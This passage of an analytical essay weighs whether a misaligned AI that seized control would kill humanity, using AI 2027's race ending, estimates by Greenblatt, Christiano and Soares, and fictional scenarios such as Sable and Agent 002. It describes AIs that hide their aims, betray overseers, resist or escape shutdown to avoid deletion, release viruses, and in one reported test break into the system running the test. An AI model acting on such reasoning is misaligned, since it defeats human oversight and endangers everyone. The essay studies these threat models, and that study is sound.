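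If the AI fears people even slightly, that fear can matter far more than the space they take up. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will someday make it lose a tenth of its future. Then *r* is a hundred times *c*. So the motive in the story requires an AI that either cares almost nothing about people and is almost certain to succeed, or still fears what they might do.

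An AI impatient to get on with its research would care more about losing a month, but that impatience would be harder to reconcile with the long wait since December 2027.

### Obstacle or threat?

The text mostly supports the first explanation, that human lives count for almost nothing. Its only stated reason for the killing is that people are in the way. The AI Futures Project adds that most people wouldn't even resist, because the AIs have captured the political institutions so thoroughly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's remark about nuclear weapons is about 2027, not 2030.

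Some details support the second explanation. Agent-5's purpose, which Consensus-1 inherits, includes eliminating potential threats. Consensus-1 might therefore see even a defeated population as a danger, perhaps because people could someday build a rival AI. The silent infection also seems cautious, since Consensus-1 wouldn't need it if it were sure that resistance was hopeless. The sailors on submarines weren't blocking any factories, but some submarines carry nuclear missiles. The scenario also describes Consensus-1 as waiting to betray people while it gathers more power, which suggests it planned the attack before it ran short of space.

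The authors could have strengthened the ending by stating this second motive. An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them if it feared them more than it cared about them, so the ending would depend less on Agent-4 being completely indifferent. But the authors would then have had to explain what humans could still do in 2030 to worry an AI that controlled all the factories and armies, and why it couldn't just take away their weapons and computers.

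### Choosing one outcome

Kokotajlo told Douthat that *AI 2027* was a best guess and "just one particular scenario". A single storyline can't show how likely the alternatives are. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that AIs that take over don't care about people at all, a 60% chance that AIs like that kill everyone, and people survive in every other case. A writer who picks the more likely option at each step will end up with extinction, although its probability is only 36%.

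Extinction could still be the most likely single ending, because the remaining 64% covers many kinds of survival, such as life in reserves, in ordinary towns under AI rule, or as uploads. The authors could therefore have written extinction as their best guess while thinking that somebody would probably survive. We can't tell from the story alone whether they did. A story also can't depict an average, such as the estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that about half of all people would die in expectation.

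Extinction is also easier to write. If some people had survived, the authors would have had to decide who they were, where they lived, what the AIs let them do and how long this lasted. The scenario covers early 2030 to 2035 in three paragraphs, which leaves little room for such detail. Kokotajlo attributes the story's tidy killing to pressure to be brief. The same pressure may also have influenced the choice of extinction, but that is only a guess.

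Humans stay in control in the second ending, so neither ending shows people surviving an AI takeover. The note about Agent-4's possible concern for humans makes such an ending a natural third branch. The AI Futures Project explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to write their own, with prizes for the best. Someone could write the survival branch without changing the plot before 2030. Consensus-1 would need to care slightly about people and look for more room on the moon or Mercury, but the surviving humans would still have no say in what it did next.

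## Would a misaligned AI have reason to leave people alive?

A misaligned AI in full control would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive, so even a very slight reason to do so might be enough. Researchers disagree about how likely the AI is to have such a reason. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die on average if AIs took over, while a 2026 reply on LessWrong gives a figure of about 89%. Both numbers are guesses, and most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about the AI's goals.

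### The case for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects that an AI that doesn't care either way about people or any other sentient beings would kill everyone.

One reason a misaligned AI might not leave people alive is that living things contain useful energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun supplies vastly more energy overall, but the AI can use both. It will harvest anything that yields more energy than the harvesting takes, and the extra speed may let its probes reach a few more galaxies. Even if the AI left living things alone, the Earth would freeze once the AI collected all the sun's light.

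People could also become a threat, because they had already built one superintelligence and could build another. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than monitoring them all indefinitely while they tried to evade it.

Soares also answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. Cows are still useful to us, but the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and the rest remain because some people like horses. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too. But he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

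Paul Christiano guessed in a comment that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth by killing everyone. He agrees that an entirely indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but he thinks the gain is so small that almost any preference about people, for or against, would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. He points out in the same discussion that societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

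Christiano also thinks a powerful AI could guard against people using very few resources. Another participant added that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. This is a good answer to Soares's point about rival AIs if the AI already controls everything, but a much weaker one if the AI is still fighting for control and has no guards to spare.

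In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up little by sparing the Earth, but denies that this makes it likely to do so. By his figures, the Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky adds that 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would keep all our bodies running if something wanted to do that. He and Christiano therefore agree that people's survival depends on whether the AI wants to keep them alive, but disagree about how likely it is to want that.

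### What a pause would cost

An AI that can reach other galaxies would lose very little by leaving people their sunlight. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that eventually giving people an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. The AI's main loss would come from delay, because distant galaxies move permanently out of reach while it makes sure that its factories don't kill anyone.

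Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains why. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a light signal that leaves the Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this sphere the affectable universe. A signal that leaves a year later gets about one light year less far, measured in today's distances. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius *r*, so the share lost in a year is:

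1 − ((*r* − 1)/*r*)³ ≈ 3/*r* = 3/16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

This fits the rounded figure of "about one part in five billion" in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020). The sphere contains roughly 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, so a pause would lead to the losses in the table below. The last column shows the number of stars lost for each of the roughly eight billion people whose lives the pause would save.

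| Length of pause | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost | Stars lost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.5 trillionths | 500 million | 0.06 |
| One month | 15 trillionths | 15 billion | 2 |
| One year | 180 trillionths | 180 billion | 23 |
| Three years | 550 trillionths | 550 billion | 68 |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore corresponds to a delay of two days to five and a half years. He guesses that the real delay would be closer to a month than a year.

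Greenblatt describes how the AI could keep the delay short. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move everyone into them, and then continue expanding. Where necessary, it would pause so that pollution didn't kill people before they were sheltered. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month. Leaving the Earth unspoiled and building in space instead would mean a longer delay, but probably less than a year and almost certainly less than three. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would have to choose something like this slower option, since it couldn't easily put whole ecosystems into shelters.

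Christiano points out that the delay from sparing people would be even shorter, perhaps hours or days, if AI advances extremely fast, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. He finds their views implausible, but if they are right, sparing us would delay AI least in the scenario described by the people most convinced that it would kill everyone.

The calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that the limits may not apply if the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating. In that case the AI would probably lose even less by waiting, because galaxies would not keep moving permanently out of reach.

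### How people would die, and what might save them

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is the most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into an estimate. He calls it low-effort and very speculative. For all his figures, he assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken effectively all power, and he counts extinction only if the takeover results in everyone being dead within 300 years.

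He gives three main causes of death. The AIs might kill people to win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. Later, industrial expansion could make the Earth unlivable, for instance by boiling the oceans. The third cause, which he thinks is unlikely, is that the AIs might actively want to kill people or do something as bad to them.

The AIs might spare people because they care about them at least a little, or because they expect someone else who cares to reward them for it. Greenblatt thinks that even an extremely weak motive of either sort could prevent most deaths from expansion, because the AIs would give up so little by sparing people. It probably wouldn't prevent many deaths from the other two causes, because an AI that needs to kill a billion people to win won't hold back for a very minor preference.

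A weak motive could also fail during the expansion. Greenblatt describes three ways this might happen:

- The AI is impatient, so losing a month costs it more than a millionth of everything it wants.
- Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI makes a mistake, or never gets around to acting on such a minor preference.

An impatient AI, meaning one that heavily discounts the future, has less to gain from a takeover that takes years and more reason to accept a deal from humans now. Consensus-1, by contrast, is about as patient as an AI could be.

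An AI would lose much more by pausing if it were racing a rival. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy doubles every seven or eight months, so an AI that paused for one month would end up about 9% smaller than a rival that didn't. If the two later divided the universe according to their strength, the slower one would lose several per cent of its share instead of 15 trillionths. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. In the scenario's race ending, the American and Chinese AIs make a bargain and merge, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

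The third problem is that AIs might neglect tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. Human organizations rarely handle such priorities well, even when they would take almost no resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, since the effort of arranging things would be small compared with the scale of the project.

Although they could still kill people as a side effect of something else, some AIs might not want to expand rapidly. Greenblatt gives this possibility little weight, because if several AIs share power, one that wants to expand may be enough to make it happen, unless the others stop that AI. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI took a small solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, its developers would treat it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. In one hacking test, the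 program that OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into had failed to start. The AI found a way into the system running the test, started the program and made it output the answer.

### Rebuilding the 50% estimate

The estimate starts with expansion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people at 85%, and the chance that this motive fails for one of the reasons above at 20%:

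0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

He rounds this to 70%. He then allows a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, so people survive expansion in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of cases. After a small adjustment for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

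| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to harm people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding them slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where more than one cause would lead to extinction. If the three causes were independent, the total would be between 22% and 23%, but the difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in each guess.

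In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die. He doesn't show exactly how he gets this, but it roughly fits his other figures. Short of extinction, expansion kills about 14% of people on average and the takeover about 20%, and active motives add a little. The total is therefore:

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

The average of about 50% combines cases where everyone dies with cases where almost nobody does, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die. It also assumes that a takeover happens. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In that case, a randomly chosen person would have about a 25% chance of dying from a takeover.

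Deaths from the takeover itself are especially hard to estimate. Greenblatt noted in the comments that human coups often kill few people, and that keeping them bloodless is often the best strategy. Others replied that coup leaders need a population to govern and other countries to trade with, whereas AIs with enough robots need neither. One participant suggested that AIs might start a nuclear war, since it would hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that this would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

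He also thinks killing people in *AI 2027* made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of taking over, because they had already won by 2030. He expects more deaths when the AIs that take over are weaker, because a less capable AI in a hurry would have more reason to kill people.

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic after the discussion. He now gives a 35% chance that expansion kills more than half of all people and about a 25% chance that it leads to something like extinction. He didn't publish a new total, but if his other figures stayed the same, the chance of extinction would rise to about a third and expected fatalities to 55–60%.

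### What does "slight" concern mean?

Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI being willing to give up a tiny share of its resources for people. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one participant objected that valuing something slightly doesn't normally mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. By this reasoning, if sparing the Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI loses about a hundred billion stars, and having billions of other galaxies doesn't make it more willing to do so.

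Greenblatt replied that he means an AI that would set aside a certain share of its resources for people, however rich it turned out to be. He agrees that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter probably wouldn't do this. But people often care about other things too. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on another planet for its resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. Another participant found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to large numbers as people are.

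On the figures in the table of delays, an AI that weighed people against stars would have to value each life more than the use of two stars to justify a month's pause, and more than the use of 23 stars to justify a year's. A sceptical commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of an AI that cares slightly about people, losing 1 point for each person it kills and gaining 1,000 points for each star it uses. The commenter reckons that this AI would spare people, since killing all eight billion would lose it far more points than it could gain from the solar system. But eight billion points are worth only eight million stars to it, and it would lose that many in 23 minutes of delay. It would kill people if it couldn't find a way to save them with less delay than that.

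These numbers are only an illustration, and an AI could easily care more. Still, they make 85% seem high if it includes AIs that add up value in this way. Greenblatt's estimate is more plausible if many AIs would follow something like a rule, such as not killing beings who already exist.

A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought it quite likely that AIs would have a rule of respecting the boundaries of other beings, because they would tend to pick it up from human culture. These AIs wouldn't care about humans in particular. They wouldn't create humans if there were none, but they would avoid trampling on those they found, and would treat a species of octopus people the same way. An AI with this rule wouldn't need to weigh the value of lives against that of stars. But later training could remove the rule, as it removes Agent-3's honesty.

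### Where would the concern come from?

Christiano's main evidence that AIs might care about us is that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures that can do nothing for them. We are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. Human kindness also evolved without anyone intending it. He adds that AIs learn to imitate people who are known for kindness, and that developers train them to behave kindly.

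*Niceness is unnatural* gives the opposing argument. Kindness helped our ancestors reproduce only indirectly, and how it works in people depends on many particular details. If those details were different in a very different kind of mind, the result would probably be far from anything we would recognize as kindness.

Soares made a similar point in an exchange with Christiano. An AI could respect people's preferences by granting their wishes, and only those who wished very carefully would survive. It might also improve people in ways they wouldn't want. Soares suspects that humans who met a young alien civilization would teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it asked for. In the comments on his post, he adds that people who protect the environment might also change it to end the suffering of wild animals. By analogy, an AI that cared about something like humans might keep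 an improved version of humans instead of us, much as Consensus-1 keeps its human-like creatures.

These examples give good reason to doubt that an AI with a little kindness would give people a future they liked, but weaker reason to expect it to kill everyone. Helping someone well requires a detailed understanding of what they want, while almost anyone's idea of respecting people includes not killing them. An AI could therefore misunderstand most of what people want and still leave them alive.

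Christiano concedes that people evolved kindness while they were less intelligent, whereas AIs keep training as they become smarter. Enough training should therefore remove an AI's kindness if kindness often lowers its score. But Agent-4's training would rarely have penalized wanting people to stay alive.

An AI might also stop caring about people after thinking about its goals. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes accepts that current chatbots seem to have many motives, including kindness, but gives about a 50% chance that a more capable AI would maximize only the strongest of them. In that case, a slight concern for people might have no effect on what the AI does.

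### Payment from somebody who cares

An AI that doesn't care about people might still have a reason to spare them, most obviously if they could offer it work or trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result economists call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both will go on existing. It doesn't show that people would produce more of what the AI wants with their land and sunlight than the AI could produce by taking those resources for itself. Similarly, after cars arrived, many horses were worth less than the hay they ate.

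A misaligned AI might also keep people alive with a view to trading with aliens. As it spreads through space, it could one day meet a civilization that would give it something in return for having kept humans alive. The estimates of Hanson and his co-authors suggest that the first meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, but a patient AI wouldn't mind the wait, and sparing people would take very little of its resources.

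The AI might also spare people as part of an acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate. Each works out what the other wants and does its part because it expects the other to reason the same way. For example, the AI might expect humans in some other part of reality, who kept control of their own AIs, to use some of their resources for what it wants in return. Christiano suggests a related idea for an AI that doesn't reason this way. A civilization could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over and reward the ones that treat people kindly, so an AI that had apparently just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't being tested.

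Greenblatt relies heavily on trade. In the comments on his notes, he gives only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. That share would be enough for a pause of about six and a half months. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, as long as the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. If the two motives were independent and both conditions always held, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. But the conditions may not hold, and he accepts that the motives are related, because if AIs rarely care about weaker beings, perhaps aliens rarely do either.

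The main objection is that a buyer might want something other than living people. Aliens who were merely curious might prefer an untouched record from the moment of the takeover, and kinder ones might want people to live in a comfortable zoo. One participant pointed out that an AI that doesn't yet know who the buyers are would benefit from keeping stored scans, because they could satisfy many different buyers. Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people would consider about as bad as death.

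This objection fits *AI 2027* rather well. Greenblatt thinks the AIs in the race ending could probably have worked out how to trade acausally before they killed anyone, so something has to explain why they don't spare people for that purpose. The brain scans could be the explanation, since they would let the AIs sell humanity later without slowing their expansion now. The AI Futures Project doesn't suggest this, and mentions only future study or revival. If the scans do serve this purpose, trade could give the AIs a strong motive to preserve something of humanity but only a weak one to leave people alive.

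Soares accepts that an AI might sell our stored minds to aliens. He and Yudkowsky give little weight to hopes that depend on this, partly because distant aliens might prefer to pay for so many other things. Nobody has evidence about what such aliens would want, or whether they exist, so 75% seems very confident.

### Why other estimates are so much higher

The commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who expects crude simulated admirers accepts most of Greenblatt's reasoning but gives no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about people even a little. The commenter assigns about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The commenter thinks humans who survived elsewhere might be too rare to have much to offer, and that aliens would have to care about humans specifically and not accept a trillion happy beings of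 some other kind instead.

If 10–15% replaces the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation and the chance of failure stays at 15%, people survive expansion in only about 9–13% of cases. The chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity rises from roughly a quarter to almost 90%. This input accounts for most of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

The 2026 reply reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its author expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, for four reasons. People would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, which would force the AI to kill everyone who was left. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity, just as relatively few fatal airliner crashes kill about half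 the people on board. And real AIs that defy people often seem irrational, so a rogue AI might not consider what it would give up by sparing us.

The author puts 29% on extinction or a tiny fraction of people living in zoo-like conditions, 8% on an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. The estimate that 89% would die given a takeover comes without any working. It can be reproduced by counting the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second:

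(29 + 8 × 0.5)/(29 + 8) ≈ 89%

If the author calculated the figure this way, it leaves out every takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people. That excludes a quiet takeover followed by a tolerable life under AI rule, which is the main outcome Greenblatt wants to include. Counting zoo scenarios as extinction affects the figure less, since only a tiny fraction of humanity survives in them.

The airliner comparison doesn't count against an average of 50% either. If half of all takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, the average would still be 50%. The irrationality objection is more serious, because arguments about how much an AI would lose by pausing only apply to an AI that acts on that calculation. Irrationality could sometimes help people too, for instance if an AI took our wishes more seriously than its main goals would justify. The argument that people would fight back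 depends on them noticing in time. In *AI 2027* hardly anyone resists, and an AI with shelters ready might persuade people to move into them voluntarily.

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures shouldn't usually change what anyone does, since even a bloodless takeover would leave people without power. Soares says he hasn't thought much about the exact outcome for people alive today, because he mainly cares about what happens to the universe as a whole. A commenter on his post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die. The commenter compared saying that death is almost certain, when the evidence doesn't support it, to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he sees no plausible way for humanity to continue after such a takeover without something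 he would call death.

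## How do other misaligned-AI scenarios end?

Most well-known AI takeover scenarios end with everyone, or nearly everyone, dead. The clearest exception is a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, in which people keep the Earth and a quarter of space because an AI on their side makes a deal with two misaligned ones. In a few other stories, some people live on under an AI's rule but have no way to ensure that this arrangement lasts.

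Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide of the same name retells the plot chapter by chapter. Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, wrote two stories in 2025. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* is about OnionAI, which thinks it knows what is good for humanity, and *Agent 002* is about a character afraid that its successor will replace it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by who, if anyone, intends it. Machines end up in charge in two of its stories, as an economy of robots in one and as a pair of AIs ruling as an oligarchy in the other. The zookeeper scenario comes from *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark.

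| Ending | Who holds power | What happens to people | Do the AIs go to space? | What remains of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's race ending | Consensus-1, for two misaligned AIs | It kills them in mid-2030 | Yes | Genomes, brain scans and human-like creatures |
| Competing AIs | Three AIs, one of them on humanity's side | They survive | Yes, the misaligned AIs get 75% of it | Humanity, with the Earth and 25% of space |
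| Sable | One AI | 10% die in the first six months of a plague, and the rest within a few years | Yes | Nothing mentioned |
| OnionAI | One AI | It kills 85% in May 2034 and the rest in August 2036 | Yes | An archive of information |
| Agent 002 | One AI | About 87% die of its virus, around 2030 or later | It plans to | About a billion people, and fewer each decade |
| Robot economy | Robots with legal rights | Most starve, some time after 2030 | Not mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
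| AI oligarchy | Two AIs | Many die in a war, and the AIs later kill the survivors | Not mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| Zookeeper | One AI | It keeps some of them | Not specified | A captive population |

### Older endings and the zookeeper

Much of the race ending in *AI 2027*, including the AI's patience, the shortage of room and the brain scans, was already in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines an AI that hides its aims while it is weak, prepares in secret and then strikes everywhere at once, perhaps with nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Or people might die because the AI covers the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computers. It might also take human brains apart and scan them if they held information it could use.

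In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern brought the idea closer to current technology in a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. An AI in a training experiment has read about AIs that turn everything into paperclips. It works out that it might be one of them and that seizing control would earn it more reward. The story spends much more time on how the AI escapes than on the world afterwards.

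Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures. In one, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans in a zoo, for roughly the reason we keep pandas. It finds them an entertaining curiosity, and the zoo takes up few of its resources. Our zoos suit visitors better than they suit pandas, so Tegmark expects the humans in the AI's zoo to be less happy than they could be.

A zookeeper AI has a slight motive to keep humans around, which Greenblatt thinks could be enough to save most people from industrial expansion. But it may only care that humans exist, not about the particular people alive when it takes over. If 10,000 people were enough for a healthy captive population, the AI could preserve the species forever and let 99.9999% of its members die. It could also keep all eight billion using very little of what it has, or let most of them grow old without children. Almost any number of people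 could therefore die in a zookeeper scenario. The people in the zoo can't do much to influence the outcome, since the AI wants nothing from them except that they exist.

### A deal that divides space

The 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when the government shuts it down. Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's failure to resist in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was a flaw.

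One of the rivals, Elaris Labs, wants a reputation for reliability and puts off using forms of AI reasoning that it can't read. Its AI, Elara-3, ends up mostly aligned. Agent-4, expecting trouble, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with the misaligned Chinese AI, which becomes Deep-2. After the American shutdown, Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet and offers help to governments that fear American domination. The United States offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let it inspect their data centres, but more than a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4 instead. By late November 2027 the two misaligned AIs control a large arsenal, partly through hacking, and have worked with terrorist groups to make viruses.

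Agent-4 and Deep-2 still think they have only a 10% chance of taking over. Neither can get into any country's nuclear command system, and the United States has so much computing power that Elara-3 will soon outpace them. Their best hope is a world war, but when Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, the United States responds only by destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then propose a settlement to Elara-3. They will leave the Earth alone, since they care little for it. Deep-2 will get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 will manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

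In this scenario, humans settle other galaxies but lose three-quarters of the space they might otherwise have had. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog misreads the ending as one in which people keep the Earth but are "forever barred from the cosmos".

People have bargaining power because, with Elara-3's help, they would probably win a war. The misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have some because they could kill an enormous number of people before losing. Even so, the deal is surprisingly generous to them. If they had a 10% chance of winning, they could expect about 10% of space from fighting, but the deal gives them 75%. A human negotiator who cared only about the expected share of space would reject the deal, because fighting would bring humanity about 90% on average.

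Elara-3 accepts because it wants to prevent the deaths and because, like the people it represents, it prefers a guaranteed quarter of the reachable universe to a gamble for all of it. Even ignoring the deaths, accepting makes sense if people value a quarter more than 90% as much as the whole. I find that plausible because a quarter would still contain about five billion galaxies. But by the same reasoning, the misaligned AIs should have accepted far less than they got, and the scenario itself says that they ask for more than their strength justifies.

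Both sides would also gain by breaking the deal later. Elara-3 could grow until it could easily defeat the others, or the others could finish a weapon that nobody could stop. So governments first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. They also search for hidden data centres, and the United States uses mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from adding to its bioweapons. Meanwhile, factories make new chips that can run only one program, a jointly designed AI that will enforce the agreement. By the end of 2028, it runs on most of the world's AI chips. It is called Consensus-1, like its counterpart in *AI 2027*, but here one of its three designers is on humanity's side.

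The deal doesn't protect everyone equally. The White House knows about the division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 mention only a public arms control treaty to the governments they advise. China's leaders learn too late that Deep-2 has betrayed them, and a world government led by the United States eventually replaces theirs.

Another reader asks why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing how it will work, and how Agent-4 could prove that it has weapons it is trying to conceal. The countries have a reasonable motive to sign, because they were desperate for the United States to stop racing ahead and the treaty makes it stop. The second question is harder to answer. Elara-3 already suspects that the weapons exist, but it gives up most of the universe largely because of a threat, and the scenario doesn't explain how it checks that the threat is real.

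The people in *AI 2027* couldn't have made this bargain, because both of the AIs that divide the future in the race ending are misaligned. Having more AIs helps people only if a powerful one is loyal. The scenario's main author thinks this is more likely when several companies are close to the front, though he is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. He also thinks that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's war games.

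### People as temporary staff

Sable never has to bargain with another AI because it stops rivals from appearing. It corrupts other companies' training runs, stirs up scandals and introduces subtle flaws into chips. Some military laboratories remain out of its reach, so it looks for a way to weaken humanity as a whole. But it still relies on people to keep its data centres running, so, according to SuperSummary, it wants a virus that lets it choose whom to save.

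The virus feels like a mild cold, and about a month later it causes twelve kinds of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and work on only eight of the twelve. A smaller version of Sable can design a personal cure in about an hour, so people devote every suitable chip in the world to running it. This is more or less what Sable wanted. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. Robots take over the jobs of the dead, and a year later the cancers start coming back.

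Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign itself without changing its goals and quickly becomes a superintelligence. It builds microscopic factories that may double as often as once an hour, and it no longer has any use for people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the survivors deliberately. Otherwise they would die when its reactors boiled the oceans, when solar collectors replaced the crops, or when a Dyson swarm blocked out the sun. Sable turns the Earth into computers, factories and probes, and the probes do the same elsewhere.

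In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction". Like *AI 2027*, they regard any particular path as unlikely, but they are confident about the ending because they think many paths lead there. This is a good defence of the claim that humans would lose to a superintelligence, but a weaker defence of the claim that the winner would kill everybody, since Christiano and Greenblatt accept that people might lose and still expect many to survive.

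Whether Sable is one AI or many is partly a matter of definition. In the book, it runs on 200,000 chips at once, like 200,000 brains that share their memories. AI in Context's 40-minute video version replaces this single mind with separate copies, as in today's systems, to show that the danger might not require any major inventions. The change hardly matters to the people in the story, because copies with the same goals have no reason to compete for human support.

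In the last story of *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the AIs need people for longer. A social media AI has learned to imitate humans and picked up something like their desire to survive. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a far more capable AI, and the two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of humanity sides with them and helps them win a global war. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the ruling AIs secretly build an economy that can run without human workers. Once it works, they harvest all living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

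In these stories, an AI's need for people delays extinction but doesn't prevent it, because an AI that plans ahead will try to end its dependence. People could use the delay to make demands, as they do in the deal over space. But Sable's victims believe it is curing them, and the oligarchy's subjects no longer have the power to investigate what their rulers are building.

### An AI that strikes too early

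Growiec's *Agent 002* is closer to the messy war that Kokotajlo considers more realistic than a silent strike. Agent 002 learns that its maker, the company Misanthropic, is training Agent 003. Agent 002 expects the company to delete it, so it attacks immediately. It erases Agent 003, but people bomb its data centres, cut undersea cables and destroy its robots, and it starts to lose. It regrets spending its early months helping users instead of preparing.

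As a last resort, the AI releases a virus in 30 places, expecting about half of humanity to die. It could not test the virus in a real laboratory, and only about 13% of people survive. Some are immune, and others live in very isolated communities. Rebuilding is easier because robots already run the electronics industry, which the AI calls a coincidence. It thinks it would probably have acted much the same without the robots.

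After winning, Agent 002 stops killing people. About a billion remain, with no say in politics or research, and they spend more and more of their time in digital worlds that it has made very hard to leave. It plans to reduce the population further by making people stop wanting children. If women had one child each on average, the population would fall to about 600,000 in ten generations without any murders. Critch and Tsimerman leave extinction through falling birth rates out of their taxonomy because it is slower than killing and arguably less urgent to prevent.

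Agent 002 kills as many people as it does because it is in a hurry, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that weaker AIs in a hurry would kill more people. Its training seems to be why some people survive. After pleasing users for so long, it hates violence, feels guilty and hopes that people will one day be grateful. Growiec gave it feelings as a literary device, but an AI without feelings could have similar preferences.

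### An AI that means well

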